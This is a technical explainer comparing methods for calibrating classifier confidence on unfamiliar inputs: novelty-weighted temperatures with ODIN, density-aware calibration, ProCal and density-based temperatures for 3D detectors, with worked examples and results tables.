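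Li and Hoiem suggest that their validation set did not have enough novelty to set the weights. Variety alone isn't sufficient, because the covariance also depends on whether the network is unusually overconfident on the unusual images in the calibration set. Xiong and colleagues found such overconfidence within a single distribution, among ordinary ImageNet photographs, when they measured novelty by distance to the nearest neighbours.

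### A case with two temperatures

Suppose a network with two labels gives every input logits that differ by 4, and that it is right on 90% of familiar inputs and 70% of unfamiliar ones. Without correction, its confidence is 0.982 on both kinds of input.

The ideal temperature makes the confidence equal the accuracy. With two labels, the confidence is *p* when 4/*T* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the ideal temperature is 4/ln 9 = 1.82 for familiar inputs and 4/ln(7/3) = 4.72 for unfamiliar ones. An equal mix of the two has an accuracy of 80%, so the best single temperature is 4/ln 4 = 2.89.

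| Temperature | NLL, familiar | NLL, unfamiliar | NLL, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 for all (fitted on familiar inputs) | 0.325 | 0.765 | 0.545 |
| 2.89 for all (fitted on the mix) | 0.362 | 0.639 | 0.500 |
| 1.82 for familiar, 4.72 for unfamiliar | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.468 |

Suppose a perfect detector assigns a novelty of 0 to familiar inputs and 1 to unfamiliar ones. At the single temperature of 2.89, the average *r* is 4 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4 on familiar inputs and −0.4 on unfamiliar ones. The covariance is −0.2 and the slope is −0.2/2.89², or about −0.024, so the loss falls as *T*₁ rises. The fit ends at *T*₀ = 1.82 and *T*₁ = 2.90. If the calibration set contains only familiar inputs, the novelty is always 0, so the covariance is zero and the data cannot determine *T*₁.

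With a perfect detector, a few unfamiliar inputs would be enough to set the weight. If 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs are unfamiliar, using two temperatures instead of the best single one lowers the total loss over all 1,000 by about 7. A useless extra parameter would typically lower it by about 0.5 by chance, so the fit should pick up the difference.

An imperfect detector loses most of the benefit. Suppose it flags 70% of unfamiliar inputs but also 30% of familiar ones. In the equal mix, the network is right on 76% of the flagged inputs and 84% of the others. The best temperatures for these two groups are 3.47 and 2.41, which give an NLL of 0.495. A single temperature gives 0.500, so the imperfect detector achieves only about 15% of the perfect detector's gain.

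### What ODIN can and cannot detect

ODIN was probably a poor choice of detector for novelty weighting, and better calibration data would not fix the problem. The weighting has to tell apart images with the same logits, so it needs a score that contains information the logits lack, but most of ODIN's score comes from the logits.

Liang and colleagues show that at a high temperature the score depends mainly on how far the top logit stands above the average of the others. With two labels, as in the gender and cat-or-dog tasks, it is approximately

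½ + (*g* + ε · *s*)/(4*T*),

where *g* is the difference between the two logits and *s* measures how strongly that difference responds to small changes in the pixels. Without the pixel changes, ε is zero and ODIN ranks images exactly as the network's own confidence does. In the artificial example, where all the logits differ by 4, it would assign every input the same novelty score, and novelty weighting would gain nothing.

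Any extra information must therefore come from *s*. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to respond more strongly to pixel changes than out-of-distribution images with the same top probability, but the sets of images they compared differed a lot. When they trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on cropped photographs from another collection, ODIN scored a familiar image higher than an unfamiliar one 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained the same type of network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and tested it on the other 20, the figure fell to 77.8%, hardly better than the 76.6% for the network's plain confidence. Unseen breeds and ages are closer to the second, harder test.

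ODIN also has to be tuned. Liang and colleagues chose its temperature and ε using 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes this as a search on a half-and-half mix of familiar and out-of-distribution images, and proposes a way to choose ε without the out-of-distribution ones. Li and Hoiem's rules did not allow them to tune the detector on their unfamiliar images, although Liang and colleagues found that the choice of out-of-distribution images for tuning made little difference.

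Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) later came close to repeating the gender task in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise gender from faces of 26-year-olds only and tested whether ODIN could detect younger faces. ODIN did no better than guessing for people in their early twenties. It ranked an unfamiliar face as more novel than a familiar one 60% of the time at ages 15 to 16, 69% at 12 to 14 and 91% at age 1. So ODIN would have detected many of the young children in Li and Hoiem's unfamiliar set but far fewer of the teenagers. The imperfect detector in the artificial example, with its 70% and 30%, is about as good as ODIN was on the 12-to-14-year-olds.

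ODIN worked on young children largely because the network was less confident about them. Their features lay between those of the men and the women. But when Park and colleagues trained a network on book reviews from 2005 to tell positive from negative, its confidence rose on later reviews. ODIN rated reviews from 2014 as more novel than those from 2005 only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A temperature based on ODIN's score would tend to be lower for the later reviews, which would raise the confidence further. A detector based on distances in feature space reached 77% on the 2014 reviews but only 51% on the one-year-olds, so neither kind of score was reliable on both tasks.

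### Fitting on unfamiliar images as well

To test whether the calibration data were at fault, Li and Hoiem broke their own rule and tuned the methods for the gender task on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar faces. Novelty weighting now did best, with an NLL of 0.297, compared with 0.328 for a single temperature and 0.313 for the ensemble of calibrated networks. These figures are too high to be averages over an equal mix, so they are almost certainly for unfamiliar faces. If so, changing the calibration data lowered the single temperature's NLL from 0.400 to 0.328, and novelty weighting lowered it by a further 0.031, which means about 70% of the total improvement came from the data.

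The remaining 0.031 is the study's only positive evidence for novelty weighting. It comes from one task and does not prove that accounting for distance from the training data helped. Because ODIN's score follows the logits so closely, *T*₁ may have lowered the confidence of uncertain predictions more than that of confident ones, whether or not the faces were unfamiliar.

A recent method deliberately makes such an adjustment. Chakraborty and colleagues use a formula of the same shape,

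*T*(*x*) = *a* · (1 − *q*(*x*)) + *b*,

where *q*(*x*) is the share of calibration examples on which the network was no more confident than on *x*. They require *a* and *b* to be positive and fit them by NLL on an ordinary calibration set. They report better calibration than a single temperature gives, including on corrupted images, although the formula contains no measure of distance. On standard datasets, they found the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy among the least confident predictions, and these are the ones whose temperature the formula raises most. To show that novelty itself helps, an experiment would have to compare a novelty-weighted temperature with one that depends on confidence alone. Li and Hoiem did not make that comparison. A score such as the distance to the nearest neighbours in feature space would give novelty weighting a better chance, because it can differ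 between two images with the same logits.

### A higher temperature for every input

Li and Hoiem also tried a range of single temperatures and plotted the NLL on familiar images against the NLL on unfamiliar ones. For gender, cats and dogs, and animals, the temperature fitted on familiar images was lower than the best one for unfamiliar images. Raising it above the fitted value generally reduced the NLL on unfamiliar images and increased it only slightly on familiar ones.

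The temperature fitted on familiar inputs minimizes their loss, so raising it slightly barely increases that loss, while the loss on unfamiliar inputs still falls as the temperature rises. In the artificial example, raising the single temperature from 1.82 to 2 adds only 0.002 to the familiar NLL and lowers the unfamiliar NLL by 0.038. For the equal mix, raising it to 2.89 achieves more than half of the improvement that two separate temperatures would bring. This makes a raised single temperature a strong alternative to novelty weighting, since it needs no detector. But the familiar images can't determine how far to raise it, and Li and Hoiem suggest collecting a small validation set that is sampled differently from the training data.

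A temperature fitted on familiar data can even shift confidence in the wrong direction on unfamiliar data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The temperatures were below 1, so they raised the networks' confidence. On the second collection, ECE changed little and in no consistent direction, but the networks became more confident in their wrong predictions.

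A more elaborate calibrator also doesn't solve the problem if it learns only from familiar data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reviews methods for networks that classify linked items, such as web pages joined by hyperlinks. Miscalibration in these networks varies with features of the links, such as how many an item has, and researchers have built calibrators specially for them. They fitted and tested those calibrators on data from a single distribution, and the paper concludes that all of them fail in the same way as ordinary temperature scaling once the data shift.

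## How does density-aware calibration turn distance into a temperature?

Density-aware calibration, or DAC, divides an input's logits by a temperature that grows with the input's distance from the training examples. Tomani and colleagues fitted the weights that convert distance into temperature on familiar images only, as Li and Hoiem had done with their novelty weight, but the distance weights did not drop to zero. On a mix of clean and corrupted images, adding DAC to temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all twelve classifiers they tested. The median reduction was about 10%, with almost no reduction for two classifiers and around 40% for two others.

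### From layers to a divisor

A network computes a new set of features in every layer. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and later ones to whole objects. Tomani and colleagues take features from layers throughout the network, usually the last layer of each block (a repeated group of layers). For an 18-layer ResNet, they use six sets of features: the output just before the first block, the outputs of the four blocks, and the logits.

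A convolutional layer produces features for every position in the image. DAC averages them over all positions to get one vector (a list of numbers) per layer, then scales each vector to length 1. The distance between two such vectors is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so it always lies between 0 and 2.

The scaling comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), in which Sun, Ming and colleagues used the same distance to detect images that fit none of a network's labels. They found that familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than out-of-distribution ones. Two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions, so without scaling, familiar images can seem far from the training data. In an ImageNet test with the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, scaling reduced the share of out-of-distribution images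 it accepted from nearly all to about 38%.

For each layer, DAC measures the distance from the input's vector to the vector of every stored training image and keeps the *k*-th smallest. Using the *k*-th nearest neighbour instead of the nearest stops a single stray training image from making an odd input look familiar. Tomani and colleagues followed Sun and colleagues in setting *k* to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, they stored a random 1% of the training images and set *k* to 10, which corresponds to 1,000 with all the images stored.

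The *k*-th distance is large where training images are sparse. The usual estimate of density is proportional to *k*/(*n* · *s*ᵐ⁻¹), where *n* is the number of stored images, *s* is the *k*-th distance and *m* is the number of features. With 2,048 features the exponent is 2,047, so a tiny difference in distance changes the estimated density enormously. DAC avoids extreme values by using the distance directly instead of the density estimate.

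If *s*₁ to *s*_L are the distances in the *L* layers, the divisor is

*S*(*x*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*_L*s*_L.

The layer weights *w*₁ to *w*_L can't be negative, because a negative weight would raise the confidence of distant inputs. If they are all zero, *S*(*x*) is the constant *w*₀ and DAC becomes ordinary temperature scaling.

Suppose two photographs both have the logits (4, 1, 0), *w*₀ is 1, and DAC uses three layers.

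| Layer | Weight | Distance, familiar photograph | Distance, unfamiliar photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Late | 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Logits | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The divisor is 1 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1.6 for the familiar photograph and 1 + 0.40 + 1.40 = 2.8 for the unfamiliar one. Dividing the logits by these numbers gives confidences of 0.81 and 0.63. Both photographs have the same logits, so their distances in the logits layer are also the same, and the difference between the divisors comes entirely from the other layers.

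The divided logits then go to an ordinary calibrator. If the calibrator is temperature scaling with *T* = 1.25, the total divisors become 2.0 and 3.5, and the confidences become 0.74 and 0.57. Temperature scaling multiplies every divisor by the same factor, so any difference in confidence between inputs with the same original logits still comes from their distances.

### Fitting the weights

Tomani and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, on uncorrupted validation images from the training distribution. They used 5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 12,500 for ImageNet.

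As with Li and Hoiem's *T*₁, a layer earns a positive weight if overconfidence on the validation images rises with distance, here after allowing for the other layers. Squared error changes how much each image counts. Suppose there are two labels whose logits differ by *g*, and let *p* be the confidence and *c* be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Raising the divisor *S* changes the squared error at the rate

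4*g*(*c* − *p*) · *p*(1 − *p*)/*S*².

This is the NLL rate multiplied by 4*p*(1 − *p*), a factor of 0.84 at a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.04 at 0.99. So extremely confident mistakes, which can dominate an NLL fit, have little influence on DAC's weights.

Heavily corrupted images can lie farther from the training data than any validation image, so DAC has to extrapolate. It assumes that the right divisor keeps rising along the same straight line, which can't be tested on the validation images. If overconfidence grows faster than the line, DAC corrects too little, and if it grows more slowly, DAC makes the network underconfident.

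Scaling the vectors also limits the correction. No distance exceeds 2, so the divisor can't exceed *w*₀ plus twice the sum of the layer weights. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 very far from the training data, and DAC, like any method with a bounded novelty score, doesn't prevent this.

### Results on corrupted images

Tomani and colleagues tested on 18 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They computed ECE separately for each kind and level, then averaged the results together with those for clean images. The table gives ECE in percent for seven of the twelve networks.

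| Dataset and network | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, with DAC added | Brier, temperature scaling | Brier, with DAC added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 | 0.678 | 0.655 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 | 0.636 | 0.633 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.28 | 6.59 | 4.81 | 0.651 | 0.646 |
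| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 | 0.617 | 0.607 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.49 | 8.81 | 8.79 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 | 0.582 | 0.581 |

For most of these networks, the single temperature removes most of the calibration error, and DAC removes part of the rest. The transformer, ViT-B, was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling slightly increased its error, and DAC only reversed that increase. Applying DAC before ensemble temperature scaling did improve on the uncorrected network, lowering the error to 3.34%. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the uncorrected ones and with equal probabilities for all labels.

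The Brier score fell by 0.023 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.011 for BiT-M, but by 0.005 or less for the other ten networks. This is consistent with the ECE results, because the Brier score squares each gap between confidence and accuracy, so closing a gap of 0.05 lowers it by only a few thousandths. But the small drops also mean that the distances did little to separate right predictions from wrong ones, since better separation would have lowered the score further. NLL fell for nine of the networks and rose very slightly for three.

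Tomani and colleagues also combined DAC with four calibrators other than temperature scaling. Across all five calibrators and twelve networks, adding DAC lowered ECE in 59 of 60 pairings. The exception was the CIFAR-100 DenseNet121 with DIA, a calibrator that reshapes the logits with a small neural network while keeping their order. In that pairing, adding DAC raised ECE from 11.02% to 15.01% and worsened the Brier score and NLL.

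When combined with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the confidences, DAC reduced both ECE and the Brier score for all six ImageNet networks but raised NLL for five of them. For ResNet152, ECE fell from 5.20% to 3.50% while NLL rose from 2.47 to 2.56. Someone who cares most about extremely confident mistakes would have reason to prefer isotonic regression alone.

Averaging across severity levels also rewards lower confidence. If every level has equal weight, clean images make up only a sixth of the average, so a single temperature somewhat above the fitted one would probably have improved the score too. Tomani and colleagues did not include that comparison. However, a uniformly higher temperature is unlikely to explain all of DAC's gain, because it would normally have worsened calibration on clean images, whereas DAC changed calibration on those images only slightly.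 The largest gains came on the most corrupted images. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with an ordinary form of isotonic regression, ECE fell by 1.6 percentage points on clean images and by 6.5 points at the highest severity.

DAC also helped a little with images that fit none of the labels. Tomani and colleagues showed the ImageNet networks photographs from 200 classes that ImageNet lacks and measured how often a familiar image got higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. DAC raised this rate from 84.9% to 85.5% for DenseNet169 and from 78.5% to 82.8% for BiT-M.

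Apart from those photographs, all the shifts were artificial corruptions, and Roschewitz and colleagues have called for tests on more tasks and on real-world shifts. Corruptions may be an easy case for DAC because they change textures and edges, which early layers detect. Using the distance with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues could distinguish close-ups of textures from familiar photographs 97% of the time, but scenes of unfamiliar places only 74% of the time.

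### DAC on text

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, tested DAC on three text tasks: judging whether a review is positive, deciding how one sentence relates to another (for instance, whether it follows from the other), and finding names in text. For each task, they trained and calibrated on one source of text and tested on that source and on others.

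Besides ECE, they measured how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. Their ranking error is zero if every right prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Test text | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, DAC | Ranking error, temperature scaling | Ranking error, DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (familiar) | 4.10 | 1.51 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
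| Restaurant reviews | 5.10 | 2.35 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| Sentence pairs (familiar) | 2.73 | 1.42 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Sentence pairs, other source | 3.92 | 2.27 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Names, broadcast news (familiar) | 5.34 | 1.62 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| Names, newswire | 12.76 | 7.91 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Names, telephone calls | 19.69 | 14.42 | 71.9 | 80.7 |

DAC lowered ECE substantially, but the ranking error rose slightly in every row. Most of these increases are smaller than the variation between runs, so DAC may not have harmed the ranking, but there is no sign that it helped. If distance had identified inputs on which the model was unusually overconfident, lowering confidence on them should have moved some wrong predictions down the ranking. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore probably came from a better overall level of confidence.

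A single temperature can also set the overall level of confidence, at least on familiar text. But it only reduced ECE from 4.42% to 4.10% on film reviews, which suggests that the temperature was poorly fitted. If so, the comparison overstates DAC's advantage.

### Why did the weights not drop to zero?

None of these experiments used DAC's distances on Li and Hoiem's four tasks, or ODIN's score in DAC's formula. The explanations for the different outcomes are therefore partly inferred, although some of the experiments test them indirectly.

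A positive weight alone is weak evidence that a layer's distances are related to overconfidence. Even if they were unrelated, chance variation in the validation images would favour a positive weight about half the time. If six such layers were independent, all six weights would be zero in only about one fit in 64. Li and Hoiem chose one weight from a grid, which can miss small values, whereas DAC sets several with a continuous optimiser. The lower ECE on test images is better evidence that DAC's weights capture a real relationship.

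The most likely reason for that improvement is that distances in hidden layers contain information that the logits lack, while ODIN's score mostly repeats the logits. Tomani and colleagues tested this by giving DAC only the logits layer. ECE fell somewhat, so part of the gain doesn't depend on hidden layers, but it fell much further when they added those layers. In the full version, DAC put most of its weight on a few layers, and the logits layer was never among them.

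Distance did not have to detect novel inputs better than ODIN for density-aware calibration to work. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests with an ordinarily trained network, ODIN ranked an out-of-distribution image as more novel than a familiar one 85.4% of the time, compared with 84.4% for nearest-neighbour distance.

Using several layers may also help, because a network's last layers discard details that don't affect its labels, but the evidence is mixed. Giving DAC every layer instead of a selection did not reliably improve it, and Tomani and colleagues suspect that the extra weights overfit. Hashimoto and colleagues built a correction that used distances in the last layer alone. It did about as well as DAC on reviews and sentence pairs (an ECE of 1.33% on film reviews, against DAC's 1.51%) but worse on names in broadcast news (3.37% against 1.62%).

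Larger and more varied calibration data could be another reason. Networks already show proximity bias on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which also provide many mistakes to learn from. A network with the 75% accuracy of Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 would misclassify about 3,100 of the 12,500 validation images, compared with fewer than 90 misclassified faces in Li and Hoiem's gender task.

The number of mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Tomani and colleagues repeated the fit with as little as a tenth of the validation images, and DAC still improved the ImageNet results. They also found no drastic loss of performance on CIFAR-10, where a tenth is 500 images, of which a network with 94% accuracy would misclassify about 30. More validation images improved calibration on clean images but worsened it on heavily corrupted ones, which they attribute to overfitting to the familiar distribution.

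Squared error is not essential for a useful weight. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, adapted the idea to systems that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions, and they fitted their parameters by NLL on familiar data. Their temperature is

*T*(*x*) = *T* · (1 + γ · tanh(*a* · *u*(*x*))),

where *u*(*x*) compares the estimated density around a detected object with the average density in the calibration set. The function tanh squeezes its input to between −1 and 1, so the temperature stays between (1 − γ)*T* and (1 + γ)*T* however unusual the object is. This prevents the extreme corrections that a straight line could produce.

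The gains over an ordinary temperature were modest. With a separate temperature for each class of object, the calibration error on corrupted data fell from 10.3% to 9.7% for a camera-based system and from 13.4% to 13.0% for a laser-based one. On familiar data, the error fell for the laser-based system but rose from 5.3% to 5.8% for the camera-based one. Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried a more natural shift, calibrating the camera-based system on scenes from Boston and testing it in Singapore, and the error fell from 8.5% to 8.0%.

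*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* argues on theoretical grounds that correcting each input separately helps only if the shift affects inputs differently, an objection that applies to all these methods. On a test set in which every image has the same corruption, much of DAC's benefit could come from raising the temperature for the whole set. That would still be useful, because DAC does it without labelled examples of the corruption. But it works only if the distances reflect the shift and the slope learned on familiar images is about right for the corrupted ones.

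### Choosing *k* and the layers

DAC isn't very sensitive to *k*. Tomani and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 with two calibrators, and DAC lowered the average ECE every time. The values Sun and colleagues recommended worked best. The low sensitivity is useful because an engineer with no unfamiliar images has little to tune *k* on.

Choosing the layers is harder. The layers that receive large weights vary from network to network, and Tomani and colleagues list the choice of layers as a limitation of the method, especially for networks with many layers. The weights also don't directly measure a layer's importance, because a layer in which all images lie at nearly the same distance can have a large weight and still barely affect how the temperature differs between images.

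### Memory and search time

DAC must store feature vectors of training images for as long as the classifier is in use, whereas temperature scaling stores one number. For a layer with 2,048 features at four bytes each, the vectors for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images take about 10.5 gigabytes. Keeping the vectors for only 1% of the images reduces that to about 105 megabytes. Each additional layer needs its own set of vectors, although earlier layers usually have fewer features.

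Discarding 99% of the images seems to do little harm. In Sun and colleagues' detection tests, storing the remaining 1% worked as well as storing all of them. Searching the full store raised the time per image from about 7 to 10 milliseconds, while searching the 1% store added no measurable time. These results are for detection, but Tomani and colleagues used the 1% store for all their ImageNet calibration results.

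For DenseNet169, DAC took 37 milliseconds per image in total, compared with 34 for the faster calibrators. Preparing it took about 14 minutes on one graphics card, mostly to extract features and search for neighbours. Ensemble temperature scaling took two and a half minutes to prepare, and DIA took about three hours.

Hashimoto and colleagues found that DAC added far more computing time on text. With exact searches in every layer, DAC needed 785 seconds to process a test set of sentence pairs that took the uncorrected model 8.4 seconds. Their own method, which searches only the last layer, took 9.1 seconds. A dozen such searches would add only about eight seconds, so the number of layers alone can't explain the gap, and the way they implemented DAC probably slowed it down too.

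Approximate searches are faster and may be accurate enough. Hashimoto and colleagues tested them on finding names in broadcast news, using their own method, which also takes the neighbours' labels into account. Compressing the stored vectors and searching only the most promising clusters cut the total time from 5.0 to 3.3 seconds and raised ECE from 1.78% to 1.92%. When they also reduced the number of features, the search returned only 0.02% of the true nearest neighbours, but ECE rose only to 2.14%. For this purpose, knowing roughly how far away the training examples are and what labels they have seems nearly as good as finding the closest ones.

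## How else can confidence be corrected by proximity or density?

Later methods use distance differently from DAC. ProCal, which Xiong and colleagues designed to remove proximity bias, uses both confidence and proximity to estimate the chance that a prediction is right. Query2Uncertainty, which Beemelmanns and colleagues built for 3D object detectors, replaces distances to neighbours with an estimated density. *DATS* (Serra and Buettner, 2025) measures how far a group of inputs lies from the classes that a network learned most recently. Each method lowered calibration error in most of its developers' tests. But much of ProCal's gain probably comes from correcting confidence more flexibly than a single temperature can. In the Query2Uncertainty tests, a separate temperature for each class helped more than density did.

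### Estimating accuracy from confidence and proximity

Unlike DAC, ProCal doesn't assume that the correction grows along a straight line with distance. From labelled calibration examples, it estimates how often predictions with a given confidence *p* and a given proximity *D* are right:

chance of being right = *f*₊(*p*, *D*) / (*f*₊(*p*, *D*) + *f*₋(*p*, *D*) · *N*₋/*N*₊).

The formula is Bayes' rule, where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions in the calibration set. The densities *f*₊ and *f*₋ measure how common the pair (*p*, *D*) is among the right and wrong predictions, respectively. Xiong and colleagues estimate each density by centring a small bell curve on every calibration example and adding up the curves. Because the pair has only two dimensions, this takes far fewer examples than estimating a density over thousands of features.

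Suppose a network is right on 80% of the calibration set, so *N*₋/*N*₊ is 0.25, and it assigns two photographs a confidence of 0.8 each. The first lies in a dense region, where *f*₊ is 3 and *f*₋ is 1.5, so its corrected confidence is 3/(3 + 0.25 × 1.5), or 0.89. The second lies in a sparse region, where *f*₊ is 0.6 and *f*₋ is 1.6, so its corrected confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.25 × 1.6), or 0.60.

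ProCal can lower confidence further than any temperature can. With two labels, a softmax never gives the predicted label less than 0.5, but ProCal could return 0.4. It doesn't change the predicted label or specify how to divide the remaining probability among the other labels, which NLL and the full Brier score require. Xiong and colleagues report ECE, PIECE and two variants of ECE, but no proper score.

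Some calibrators output only a limited number of distinct confidences, which a smooth density describes poorly. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy. For these calibrators, ProCal has a second version, which sorts the calibration examples into bins by both confidence and proximity and then applies the rule

new confidence = *p* + λ · (accuracy of the bin − average confidence of the bin).

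The shrinkage factor λ is 0.5 in all the experiments, so the method corrects only half the gap it measures. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75, every confidence in it falls by 0.05.

Correcting only half the gap makes sense when bins are small. Let *g* be the true gap in a bin and *v* the sampling variance of the measured gap. On average, the correction changes the squared error of the confidences by

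−(2λ − λ²) · *g*² + λ² · *v*.

With λ = 1 this is −*g*² + *v*, and with λ = 0.5 it is −0.75*g*² + 0.25*v*, so the half correction is better when *g*² is less than 3*v*. For a bin of 167 examples with an accuracy of 75%, *v* is about 0.0011. If the true gap is 0.10, the full correction is slightly better. If the gap is 0.03, the full correction slightly increases the error on average, while the half correction still reduces it. Barbera and colleagues describe the same trade-off for proximity bins in general, where narrower bins group more similar inputs but hold fewer examples, which makes their estimates noisier.

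### What the Brier guarantee assumes

Xiong and colleagues prove that the binning version lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. The theorem covers only classifiers with two labels. It also requires the calibration examples and the later inputs to come from the same distribution, so it guarantees nothing for unfamiliar inputs. The proof uses λ = 1, while the experiments use λ = 0.5, which by the formula above still gives three-quarters of the improvement proved for λ = 1 when data are plentiful.

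The proof doesn't depend on proximity, so the case for using proximity rests on the experiments. Sorting the examples by file size or at random would give the same guarantee, although the gaps in the bins would probably be smaller, and so would the improvement. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) makes the same objection to the theorem that PIECE is never smaller than ECE, which holds for any variable used in place of proximity. It also points out that reducing proximity bias doesn't necessarily improve calibration overall.

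### How much of ProCal's gain comes from proximity?

Adding ProCal to temperature scaling lowered ECE in every test Xiong and colleagues tabulate, but adding it to isotonic methods sometimes raised ECE. The table shows ECE and PIECE, both multiplied by 100. iNaturalist is a collection of wildlife photographs in which many species have few examples. MultiNLI Mismatch tests whether a language model can tell how two sentences are related, using kinds of text missing from its training data. The sketches are drawings of ImageNet objects.

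| Test data | Calibrator | ECE, alone | ECE, with ProCal | PIECE, alone | PIECE, with ProCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Temperature | 2.03 | 0.70 | 2.34 | 1.43 |
| iNaturalist | Multi-isotonic | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| MultiNLI Mismatch | Temperature | 1.70 | 1.22 | 3.03 | 2.78 |
| MultiNLI Mismatch | Isotonic | 0.88 | 1.43 | 2.46 | 2.61 |
| Sketches | Temperature | 7.60 | 2.38 | 7.95 | 3.27 |
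| Sketches | Multi-isotonic | 0.28 | 1.22 | 4.24 | 2.73 |

Adding ProCal to temperature scaling makes the correction depend on proximity and, at the same time, lets it take almost any shape, whereas temperature scaling fits a single number. Multi-isotonic regression is also flexible but doesn't use proximity, and on iNaturalist it achieves about three-quarters of the same drop in ECE. A cleaner test would first estimate accuracy from confidence alone, using ProCal's density formula, and then add proximity, but Xiong and colleagues do not report one.

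The large gain on sketches also reflects the harm done by temperature scaling more than the benefit of using distance. The network's ECE on sketches was 3.91% before any correction, and a temperature fitted on photographs raised it to 7.60%. ProCal's ECE was slightly lower without the temperature (1.96%) than with it (2.38%).

The differences on MultiNLI are too small to support a firm conclusion either way. Both changes in ECE are about half a percentage point, and the test set has just under 10,000 sentence pairs and allowed no repeated runs. Each PIECE bin has only about 65 pairs, so chance could account for most of a PIECE between two and three. ProCal also raised ECE when combined with isotonic regression on a version of ImageNet that has few images for many of its classes (8.05% to 8.58%), and with histogram binning for a ViT on ordinary ImageNet (4.69% to 6.88%). These calibrators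 had already fitted a flexible curve to the calibration examples, and a second fit to the same examples probably added more noise than information.

The best evidence for proximity is the last row of the table. Multi-isotonic regression had a low ECE on sketches because opposite errors cancelled out, and adding proximity reduced PIECE from 4.24% to 2.73%. With 50,000 sketches, that drop is too large to be chance. ProCal learned the correction from photographs only, so the link between proximity and overconfidence carried over to drawings. But ECE rose by almost one percentage point, so ProCal is worse for getting the average confidence on sketches right, though better for identifying which sketches to distrust.

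*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* compares ProCal with a much simpler method on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The simpler method sorts predictions into ten bins by the confidence of the top label, then replaces each confidence with the fraction of predictions in its bin that were correct. It uses one set of bins for all 1,000 labels, whereas standard histogram binning uses a separate set for each label.

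| Network | ECE, multi-isotonic | ECE, multi-isotonic with ProCal | ECE, ten bins | PIECE, multi-isotonic | PIECE, multi-isotonic with ProCal | PIECE, ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiT | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 1.41 | 1.70 |
| MLP-Mixer | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 3.41 | 2.08 | 3.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.35 |
| ViT | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.20 |

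The ten bins, which don't use distance, gave the lowest ECE for all four networks. They also gave the lowest PIECE for the ResNet and the ViT, on which ProCal had almost no effect. ProCal reduced PIECE clearly for the MLP-Mixer and somewhat for BeiT, so proximity was much more informative for some networks than for others.

Low calibration error had a drawback here too, because many predictions tie when there are only ten possible confidence values. On CIFAR-10, the ten bins cut the rate at which a ResNet-50's right predictions ranked above its wrong ones from 92.1% to 84.7%. The comparison also covers only familiar images, and ProCal might do relatively better under distribution shift.

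### Density for detected objects

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their method on a camera-based and a laser-based detector. Both represent each candidate object as a vector of 256 features. For each class, they fitted a normalizing flow to the vectors of training detections that matched a real object.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible function *h*. It turns the training vectors into points that follow a simple bell-shaped distribution with density *b*. The density *q* of a new vector *z* then follows from

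log *q*(*z*) = log *b*(*h*(*z*)) + log |det *J*(*z*)|,

where *J*(*z*) is the matrix of derivatives of *h*, and its determinant measures how much *h* stretches the space around *z*. The method averages the densities for the different classes, weighted by how common each class is. It then clips the logarithm of the result at the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of the training values. The score *u*(*x*) is the number of standard deviations by which this value differs from its average on the calibration set.

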